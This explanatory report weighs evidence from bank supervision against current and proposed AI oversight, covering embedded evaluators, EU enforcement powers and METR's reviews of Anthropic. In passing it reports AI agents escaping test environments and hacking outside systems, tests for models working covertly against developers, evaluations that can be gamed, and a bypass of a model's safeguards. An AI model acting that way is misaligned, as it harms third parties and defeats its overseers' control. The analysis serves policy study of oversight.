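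The survey records managers' opinions, and some managers blame banks for everything. The results held after adjusting for how much each firm complained about finance in general, which removes some of this bias. Industries that depend on outside finance also grew faster in countries where firms reported less corruption in banks, so the answers do seem to reflect real differences in lending. The bigger limitation is that the survey included no questions about supervisors. A manager who had to bribe a loan officer would give the same answer whether the supervisor had arranged the bribe, ignored it or known nothing about it. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that supervisors' legal powers reduce corruption in lending, but much weaker reason to think that they increase it.

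### The same bank under two examiners

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) tested leniency directly, using the alternating examination schedule that Correia and colleagues later used to study the 2008 crisis. It covered state-chartered banks from 1996 to 2010. State officials take turns examining these banks with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, at intervals of 12 or 18 months that the law fixes in advance. The bank's condition doesn't determine whose turn it is, so if federal examiners keep giving the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do, the difference must come from the examiners.

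| | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Share of downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Share of all upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The average bank's rating worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state examination. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, the rating that leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits when federal supervisors had their turn, but their lending grew at the same pace.

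These figures could mean that federal examiners were too harsh, but other evidence suggests that state examiners were too soft. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, and in states whose banks repaid less of their 2008 bailout money. Banks with a wider gap were also more likely to become "problem banks" later, with the likelihood rising by 40% for each standard deviation in the gap. But a problem bank is by definition one with a rating of 4 or 5, so harsh grading itself accounts for some of them. The economists adjusted for earlier ratings, but they caution that they haven't proved that leniency caused the damage.

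The state of the local economy had the strongest influence on the gap. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened it by about 50%, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by about 20%. When a state official closes a bank, or forces it to merge with one from elsewhere, the state may lose jobs and loans, which matters most in a recession. Competence mattered too, because the gap was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners. Having more examiners per bank or more money per dollar of bank assets made no clear difference.

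Measures of corruption explained almost none of the gap between federal and state examiners, which was no wider in states with more convictions of public officials, weaker integrity laws or poorer institutions. However, in the January 2012 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states, so this conclusion seems sensitive to the measures they chose. Their design also can't detect favours that federal and state examiners do equally often.

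State examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal examiners, towards banks one standard deviation larger. Larger banks pay the states higher fees, so examiners may have been protecting that income. But larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, and the finding is consistent with any of these explanations.

Much of the leniency in these data can therefore arise without bribes or promises of a job. An official who spares a weak bank to protect local lending may sincerely believe that this serves the public. The cost falls partly on the deposit insurer, which collects premiums from banks in every state.

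### Picking a supervisor

An American bank can choose between a state and a national charter, and a state bank can also choose whether to join the Federal Reserve System. These choices determine its main federal supervisor. Supporters say that competition between supervisors lets banks escape an overbearing agency and pushes agencies to drop pointless rules. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 1974 that it encouraged agencies to compete by being lax.

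The best-known case is Countrywide, a mortgage lender that moved in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient agency that Congress later closed. According to the government's inquiry into the financial crisis, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, it moved because the OCC was examining its property appraisals more closely and the Federal Reserve had criticised one of its riskier types of mortgage. State banking departments advertise how accessible they are.

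Banks also switch charters for reasons other than escaping strict supervision. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a national to a state charter and back again. Small banks tend to prefer state charters, which have lower fees, and banks that want to open branches in other states tend to prefer national ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state are related to how far the state's ratings differ from federal ones, but that charter switches and relocations were fairly rare. The option to switch could still make supervisors lenient even if few banks use it, because an agency that depends on a few large banks for its fees has reason to worry about losing one.

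### Lobbying and penalties

Banks can also try to influence the supervisor they already have. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that US regulators were 44.7% less likely to start a severe enforcement action against a bank that lobbied. If 10% of similar banks that didn't lobby faced one, about 5.5% of those that lobbied would. The actions he counted as severe include written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and orders that follow automatically from low capital.

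Lambert concludes that capture explains this gap better than the information lobbyists provide, though information could still play a part. Lobbyists may give officials accurate information about a bank that looks worse on paper than it is, and the officials may rightly leave it alone. If that were the main explanation, banks that lobby should turn out to be sound. The Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a summary of the same research, reports that their default risk was 12% higher and their return on assets almost 50% lower. They had also expanded faster before the financial crisis and had more bad loans after it. The effect of lobbying was strongest for national banks that lobbied the OCC.

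Banks choose whether to lobby, so Lambert looked for factors that influence that choice but not the penalties. His 2015 working paper used the distance from a bank's headquarters to Washington and the number of offices it had at the start. The number of offices is questionable, because supervisors may hesitate to shake public confidence in a bank with many branches even if it never lobbies. To try to address this, he repeated the analysis without the large banks. The estimates also changed between versions. The rise in default risk was 5% in 2015 and 12% in the published summary. Lambert could count only public orders, so if supervisors were privately pressing lobbying banks to make repairs, they would wrongly appear lenient in his results.

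Even so, the study is the best evidence here of banks getting favours from supervisors. Consistent with this, the earlier version reports that lobbyists who had worked in public office were more effective at reducing the chance of an order, especially when regulators were issuing many orders.

### From supervisor to banker

People often move between regulatory agencies and banks. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites earlier research finding that 31% of 994 listed American financial firms had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. Critics suspect that officials who want such a job go easy on possible employers. Another explanation for this hiring is that banks pay for people who understand the rules, which rewards officials for learning them well.

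The two explanations predict different patterns of departure. If banks reward leniency, fewer officials should move to banks when their agency is strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 career histories of current and former regulators from a networking website and compared their moves with the number of severe orders in each state and year. Contrary to this prediction, more officials left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy, and many more joined the agencies. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the states whose examiners most often got jobs in finance were tougher on banks, but they used the same number to measure both the quality of examiners and the temptation to favour banks.

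Lucca and his co-authors call their own test naive. It tracks whole agencies, so it would miss an examiner who overlooked one bank's losses and joined that bank a year later. Banks under many orders also need people who know how to satisfy the agency, which could raise departures from the agency even if some of the hires were rewards. This demand for expertise may also give officials a reason to prefer complicated rules, if they expect to sell their knowledge of them.

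Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. The firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% on the day they announced a hire. Investors could have been expecting favours or better management. But in the following quarter, firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and the firms borrowed less relative to their capital. Firms that employed former regulators also more often had a senior manager in charge of risk and a board risk committee.

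These changes did not appear when a firm hired someone from an agency that didn't regulate it. If the hires brought only general expertise in risk, their former agency shouldn't matter, so the hires may be partly a response to pressure from the firm's own supervisor. Shive and Forster looked for lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire and found little evidence of either. Their data covered only public actions, and they conclude that any trading of favours is not flagrant.

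A paper summarised by Legal History Blog (2023) argues that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries American agencies used the prospect of a career in banking to attract able examiners at low pay. Agency leaders thought that banks gained too, since the country had many small banks and few trained bankers. The drawback today is that agencies lose staff sooner. Lucca and colleagues estimate that 88% of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, against 64% of those who started two decades later. People with a master's degree, a doctorate or a law degree stayed about two years less than others.

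The two American findings on former officials can both be true. Officials who become executives seem to make a firm safer, while those who become lobbyists seem to help it avoid penalties. A rule covering all departures would treat both groups the same.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Some direct evidence supports legal independence as a safeguard. *Bank Supervision and Corporate Finance*, an earlier version of the corruption study by Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, covered almost 5,000 firms in 49 countries. Powerful supervisors were again associated with more corruption, but the link was weaker where the supervisor was independent of both the government and the banks. This evidence has the same weaknesses as the later version, and Barth and colleagues found no link between independence and banking crises.

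There is better evidence that supervisors favour banks less when they are distant from local interests than when they have legal independence. US federal examiners were tougher than state ones, and Altavilla and colleagues found that moving supervision to the European level improved lending most in financially stressed countries. A law that protects officials from dismissal doesn't stop them from worrying about the local economy or remove bankers from the agency's governing bodies. SVB's chief executive was on the board of the Reserve Bank that supervised his bank.

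The case for **stable funding** rests mostly on argument. Politicians can pressure an agency whose budget the legislature votes on each year, and banks can pressure one that depends on their fees. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where the legislature controlled the agency's budget, but the effect disappeared when they accounted for other features of the agency. Their finding on large banks is consistent with an effect of fees but doesn't isolate one. The evidence is better on how agencies spend their money, since training was associated with less leniency and the size of the budget was not.

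**Rotation** is usually proposed as moving individual examiners from bank to bank within one agency, but none of these studies tests whether that reduces favours. The evidence is on alternating between agencies, which exposed the gap in ratings because two examiners judged the same bank in turn. Alternating also made supervision softer. Before it began, both agencies oversaw state-chartered banks in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and thrifts over the two years on either side of the change, and found that the state-chartered banks' ratings improved and they reported fewer bad loans. Alternating saved paperwork by removing the stricter examiner half the time. Adding a second examiner therefore helps, but having the two take turns may hurt. The argument for moving individual examiners is that they grow sympathetic to banks they know well,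 though a new examiner takes time to understand a bank.

The evidence for **publishing supervisors' decisions** is only indirect. The benefits that Beck and his co-authors found in 37 countries came from information that banks published about themselves, not from openness about what supervisors did. Publication does make abuse easier to find. Lambert could detect the advantage held by banks that lobby only because severe orders are public, and nobody outside the agencies can run the same test on private warnings. But publishing a harsh rating could start a run on a bank that might have recovered, which is a reason to delay publication.

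In the evidence, courts matter mainly because they let investors act on what banks disclose. They did not make broad supervisory powers beneficial in any group of the 37 countries. Appeals also tend to favour banks, because a bank can contest a rating it thinks too harsh but nobody appeals against one that is too generous. The bank has no reason to, and the depositors and taxpayers who would bear the losses never see the rating. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results* advises American banks that this is a good time to contest ratings, because senior staff may be willing to correct findings that don't fit the agencies' new priorities.

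## How do the powers of AI overseers compare with those of bank supervisors?

Bank supervisors can enforce their decisions, but few of the people who check AI companies can. As of December 2026, the outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can look closely and publish much of what they find, but they cannot order a change. The European Commission can order changes, although it has had that power for only four months and does not approve models before release. The US government has used export rules to force one company to withdraw two models. Several proposals would give AI overseers more of the powers that bank supervisors have. The banking evidence relevant to each proposal depends on whether the overseer would act once, at release, or continuously.

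### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission can examine a firm, penalise it and shut it out of a line of business, as a bank supervisor can, but it can't remove managers, and developers don't need a licence from it to train a model.

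Nobody knows yet how the Commission will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's powers.

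American states rely mainly on disclosure. California and New York require developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, to publish a safety framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards that report what their models can do and how dangerous they are. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's June 2026 proposal for stronger rules, notes that these duties do not include regular review by independent evaluators. Illinois passed its own transparency law in early 2026. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that earns billions. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's law in December 2025, she said that large developers would be assessed by a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

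No federal law gives AI overseers powers comparable to those of bank supervisors. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, without specific authority to block a release or a fixed threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused the White House's request.

In June 2026 the government went further. Fortune (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that his team had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls within four days of the model's launch. Anthropic said it had to disable Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers to comply, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals. Lutnick lifted the controls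 on 30 June under negotiated conditions.

So the federal government's mildest action was an informal request, and its harshest was an order that took two models off the market. A bank supervisor has half a dozen steps in between, and the bank usually knows which one comes next. The government's main addition since the spring is voluntary review. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft agreed to submit models to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by early July officials were pressing Meta to do the same.

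### What the companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use.
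2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and leaves the policing to the companies. Large banks have had these four layers for years, and a supervisor checks whether they work. In May 2022, supervisors issued urgent findings on Silicon Valley Bank's board, risk department and internal audit team. No official has the job of checking these layers at the companies that signed the Accord.

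Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outsiders more access than the Accord calls for. In October the company said six METR staff had employee-like access and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge because each assessor gets only the access its study needs. That access can still be broad, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased model versions. METR will look for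 misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks is much like contract work.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims. Two of these are that training did not give models a reason to work covertly against their developers, and that OpenAI could detect it if they did. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit what readers can check.

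A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. A bank examiner who heard the same thing from a loan officer would write it up as a finding and expect a plan to fix it. The bank also could not choose which parts of its business the examiner looked at.

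Bank examiners are at a disadvantage in one respect, because almost everything they write stays secret. An AI evaluator can warn the public about a problem that a bank examiner could raise only with the bank.

### Proposals for stronger oversight

Peter Wills makes the fullest case for copying bank supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. He defines supervision as wide powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Under his proposal, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff. At first they would mostly pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they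 could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

Supervision is attractive because a government can start before it knows enough to write detailed rules, learn from what officials see inside the companies, and tighten its requirements later. Officials would also find out about powerful models that companies use internally and have not announced. Wills admits that supervisors may defer to companies that could offer them much higher salaries, that their remit may keep growing, and that hackers will want the secrets they hold.

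Wills calls supervision a tested model, well established in aviation, nuclear power and drug safety. Tarullo (2026) thinks that bank supervision has few parallels, if any, elsewhere in administrative regulation, and that the US banking agencies have never stated even a moderately clear principle to guide it. Both can be right about inspection, which many industries have. But Tarullo finds the wide discretion that Wills wants to borrow unusual and poorly defined, so a legislature that copied it would be adopting a power that the banking agencies have not worked out themselves.

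In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposed AI oversight modeled on the US aviation regulator. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a public agency or private firms that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's proposal of the same title would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

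The September essay added the proposal for embedded evaluators and the banking precedent for them. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to accepting them and asked governments to require them at the other leading companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and a slower pace for the most capable models in general.

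Anthropic is an interested party. It wants the law to impose on its rivals costs that it has already accepted, and critics accuse it and OpenAI of using safety fears to protect themselves from competition and liability. However, the June plan would exempt most small developers and let the government stop Anthropic's own products. Anthropic also asks for protection against political favouritism, which any company would want, though events later that month suggest the concern is reasonable. The company's interest is a reason to check the details of its proposals, especially who picks the evaluators, rather than to dismiss them.

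*Who Can Say No?*, an October paper by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), argues that Amodei's plan leaves out three things that make bank supervision work: the bank does not pay the supervisor directly, the supervisor can take a series of escalating steps, and the last step is a power to act. The paper proposes paying evaluators from a pooled fund run by an independent body. Concerns would go to a named senior person, then the company's board, then that body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

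American state banking departments also depend on fees from the banks they supervise, so the first of the three contrasts is oversimplified. The difference is that a bank cannot stop paying after a harsh rating, although it can sometimes switch to another agency.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract and legislate later. They point out that American bank supervision began in a similar way. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments with each other, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. An expelled bank could not settle payments and would soon lose its customers. It is less clear what an AI company would lose by leaving a contract, so a contractual stop power would probably last only as long as the company tolerated it.

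Others disagree about when the check should happen. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that anything a company must do before a release could easily be rushed. She would assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objects to any approval agency. He told Amodei's supporters that it would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would queue for approval while China imposed no such limits (Fortune, August 2026). At the other extreme, a Senate bill from Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill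 to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

### Can someone without sanctions be a supervisor?

Julie Andersen Hill, a bank-law scholar, thinks the banking comparison fails because Amodei's evaluators could investigate and report but would have no legal authority to stop a model's training or release. Without that authority, she told CNBC in September, she did not know what they would be doing there. If the company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, they look to her like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without anyone's permission. She argued that if AI companies really believe their technology could destroy society, they need an independent supervisor with the power to shut it down. Her comments, summarised by 凤凰网, came before Anthropic and OpenAI published their terms, but neither company has since given evaluators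 the authority to stop training or release.

She also said that a bank examiner works from a detailed body of law. Frontier AI has no rules that specify what is forbidden, where an evaluator has discretion, or what follows from a serious finding. An examiner can tell a bank that its capital is 7% and the minimum is 8%. An embedded evaluator mostly checks a company against its own commitments, so there are fewer possible violations to find at a developer that has committed to little.

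Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security firm XBOW tests unreleased models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others, confirmed that evaluators cannot veto a release. They can still be useful by finding risks the developer missed and making sure it knows about them when it decides whether to release the model. Most bank supervision also ends in discussions with the bank, and the banks that received the most attention from the Federal Reserve were safer although they did not get significantly more formal warnings.

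But those conversations were with people who could cap a bank's growth or dismiss its managers, and the 17-country study by Delis and Staikouras linked lower risk to sanctions rather than to visits alone. All of the natural experiments in banking involved examiners with powers, so nobody has measured how much effect examiners would have without them. Hill is therefore right that evaluators lack a supervisor's authority, but it is unproven that they are useless. She accepts that bank supervisors also have failings, including missed collapses, closeness to the industry and costs that favour large firms.

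### The nearest banking counterparts

The table matches each AI measure, existing or proposed, with the part of bank oversight it most resembles.

| AI measure | Status in December 2026 | Nearest banking counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and system cards | Law in California and New York | Disclosure rules | No outside auditor has to check them |
| The Commission's evaluations, market limits and fines | EU law, enforceable since August | Examination backed by formal orders | No licence to revoke |
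| Export controls on a model | Used in June | Order to leave a line of business | No lighter steps first |
| The Accord's four layers | Voluntary | A bank's own risk staff, auditors and board | No supervisor checks them |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Resident examiners without sanctions | They may publish, on terms agreed with the company |
| Developer licence | Proposed by Wills | Bank charter | Needed only for very large training runs |
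| Release approval | Proposed by Amodei | Approval of a new activity or of a bank's own risk model | Repeated for every new model |
| Supervisor with a stop power | Proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Resident examiners with sanctions | Rests on a contract at first |
| Speed limits on AI that builds AI | Proposed by Amodei | Caps on credit growth | Research speed is harder to measure than credit |

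Embedded evaluators are the hardest AI overseers to match with a counterpart in banking. They have roughly the access of a resident examiner and the powers of an outside auditor, and they publish more than either usually does. The evidence on both private monitoring and examiners is therefore relevant to them.

### Evidence on release approval

The closest banking evidence on release approval comes from supervisors' approval of banks' own risk models. In both cases a firm builds something, produces much of the evidence about how risky it is, and gains if the official accepts a low estimate of the risk. German supervisors approved models that turned out to be too optimistic. Their experience is most relevant to the parts of Anthropic's plan in which an outside evaluator reviews the developer's own tests. Where a government agency or a licensed laboratory runs its own tests, public stress tests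 are a better comparison, and banks adapted to those.

Release approval also resembles a decision on whether banks may enter a business such as securities trading. The banking record gives little guidance on this, because the results for limits on activities reversed between one wave of crises and the next. For a developer licence, the relevant findings are those on bank charters. Heavier paperwork had no reliable link to crises, and refusing more applicants was associated with poorer access for customers. A rule that applies only above a large training run would keep out fewer newcomers than a charter, which every bank needs before it can take deposits.

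### Evidence on continuing supervision

Most of the remaining evidence would apply to a government supervisor of the kind Wills describes. That evidence includes the natural experiments on savings and loan associations, Federal Reserve districts and surprise inspections, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, and the leniency of American state examiners. It would also apply to Toner's quarterly assessments, since they would take place whether or not a release was near. They would be four times as frequent as the yearly examinations that US rules require for larger banks.

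Only part of this evidence applies to the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Italian inspections show that outsiders with access can uncover hidden problems, which is the evaluators' main task. But the findings that banks then stopped refinancing weak firms and that authorities closed failing banks sooner involve officials who could compel a bank to act. Private monitoring is a better guide to the effects of what evaluators publish. It had no reliable link to crises and seemed to reduce corrupt lending only where investors could turn to good courts. Similarly, for an evaluator's report to have an effect, a government, customer or court would have to be able to act on it.

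Cross-country studies found no reliable link between official supervisory power and banking crises, and this result applies to the new AI statutes, especially the European one. The surveys counted powers on paper, so the European Commission would have counted as having most of its new powers on 2 August 2026, before using any of them.

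## Which banking findings carry over to AI oversight?

A banking finding carries over to AI if the mechanism that produced it also operates in AI oversight. Nobody can compare outcomes yet, because the European Union's AI enforcement powers are four months old and there is no long record of AI failures to study. The mechanism test rules out some findings, such as the link between generous deposit insurance and banking crises. That link exists because insured depositors stop monitoring their banks, and AI companies have no depositors.

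Four of the six findings tested here likely carry over: legal powers alone do not predict safety, overseers see problems but act late, firms' own measurements shift in their favour, and overseers need distance from the firms they check. It is uncertain whether examinations inside AI companies will change what the companies do. Compliance costs are unlikely to drive out small developers under the current proposals, although access to one of the strongest models has narrowed for another reason.

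Most of the public evidence on AI concerns Anthropic, whose risk reports METR has reviewed several times. "Likely" therefore means that the mechanism is visible at one or two leading companies and that no objection rules it out.

### Powers on paper

Countries that gave bank supervisors broad legal powers did not reliably have fewer crises. The natural experiments suggest this is because banks became safer when supervisors spent more time on them, which legal powers alone don't guarantee.

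Legal powers and enforcement already differ in AI oversight. In June the US government had no statute written for overseeing AI, but it used export rules to take two Anthropic models off the market within days. The European Commission has had explicit powers since August but was still preparing formal investigations in early December. It also buys some of the expertise it needs. METR reports income from a contract to help the European AI Office develop methods for assessing whether developers could lose control of their models.

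A power can also come with conditions that make it hard to use. In October Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

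Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2% chance of enabling a $10 billion cyberattack within a year. The damage would be far above the limit, but the company's lawyers could argue that a 2% chance is not an imminent risk. A survey like the World Bank's would still record that officials may stop a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

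The main objection is that the banking result is weak. The samples were so small that researchers would usually have missed even a large benefit. A power may also work as a threat without anyone using it, since a developer that knows a regulator can block its product may test more carefully from the start. These are good reasons not to call legal powers useless, but a new statute is still not good evidence that models have become safer. The banking finding likely carries over in that limited form.

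### Examiners inside the company

Close examination changed banks in two steps. Examiners found problems the bank had hidden or overlooked, and the bank then corrected them, knowing that the examiners could return and that their agency could impose sanctions.

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is decent evidence for the first step. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, and relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

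By November, METR's staff had read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to reach that view.

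The evidence for the second step is weaker. After METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report in an earlier review, it expected the company to revise the public version. That is a real correction, but it is a far smaller burden than changing how a model is trained or delaying its release.

Dave Karpf thinks the second step won't happen. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that bank supervisors are inside banks only because the government requires it, and that monitoring fails without the threat of large fines. He compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. The banking studies can't test this claim, because all the examiners they cover were backed by sanctions.

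Scale is another difficulty. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Six METR staff now have employee-like access at Anthropic, which would be plenty for a small savings and loan association but is few for a company of that size. After the surprise inspections in Portugal, banks changed their lending only in the sectors that inspectors had examined. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so misbehaviour in smaller runs could likewise go uncorrected.

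Evaluators can probably find problems, but nobody yet knows how often their findings will lead companies to make expensive fixes.

### Seeing a problem and acting late

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found serious weaknesses in 2021 but had not issued an order when the bank failed in 2023. The evidence was ambiguous, several offices had to agree, and intervening in an apparently healthy bank was harder to defend than waiting.

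The evidence about AI is at least as ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. METR published its view on the early warning threshold on 5 November, about 16 weeks after the mid-July date that the view concerns.

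AI overseers also have less time to act than bank supervisors. METR's reviews of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were only 12 weeks apart, while Fed supervisors took nine months to turn their doubts about Silicon Valley Bank's governance into a lower rating. If new versions kept coming every 12 weeks, an AI overseer that took nine months to act would be about three versions behind.

It is also unclear who should act. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official told Axios that companies have every right to slow their own models if they think the situation is so dire. If a company and the government each wait for the other, the company will act later than either would alone.

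The June export controls are the best counterexample to regulatory delay, since the government acted within four days of a launch. But officials had a specific complaint about a product already on the market, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also moved quickly once depositors ran. Regulators delay before that point, while the signs are mixed and the firm is doing well.

This banking finding likely carries over to AI oversight. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. That would speed up the reporting of clear findings, but it would do little when an evaluator thinks a threshold has only "plausibly" been crossed.

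### Measurements that favour the firm

German banks' own models underestimated defaults where low estimates saved the banks capital, which could happen through many small judgements without anyone lying.

AI developers make similar judgements about danger. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents, offered answers that were too coarse and framed its questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the company's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

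In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the company might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

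Suppose a safeguard became compulsory once AI doubled the speed of a company's research, and the best estimate of the speed-up were 1.97 times, with a standard error of 0.3. The company could truthfully say that its best estimate was below the threshold, even though the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. Under Basel II, a bank could hold slightly less capital each time it lowered its risk estimate, whereas with a threshold nearly all the gain comes from getting the estimate just below it. Overseers should therefore expect the most optimistic judgements when estimates are close to the threshold.

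American examiners disagreed most about a bank's management, the rating that depends most on judgement. The room for judgement in AI oversight seems to be growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built, and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

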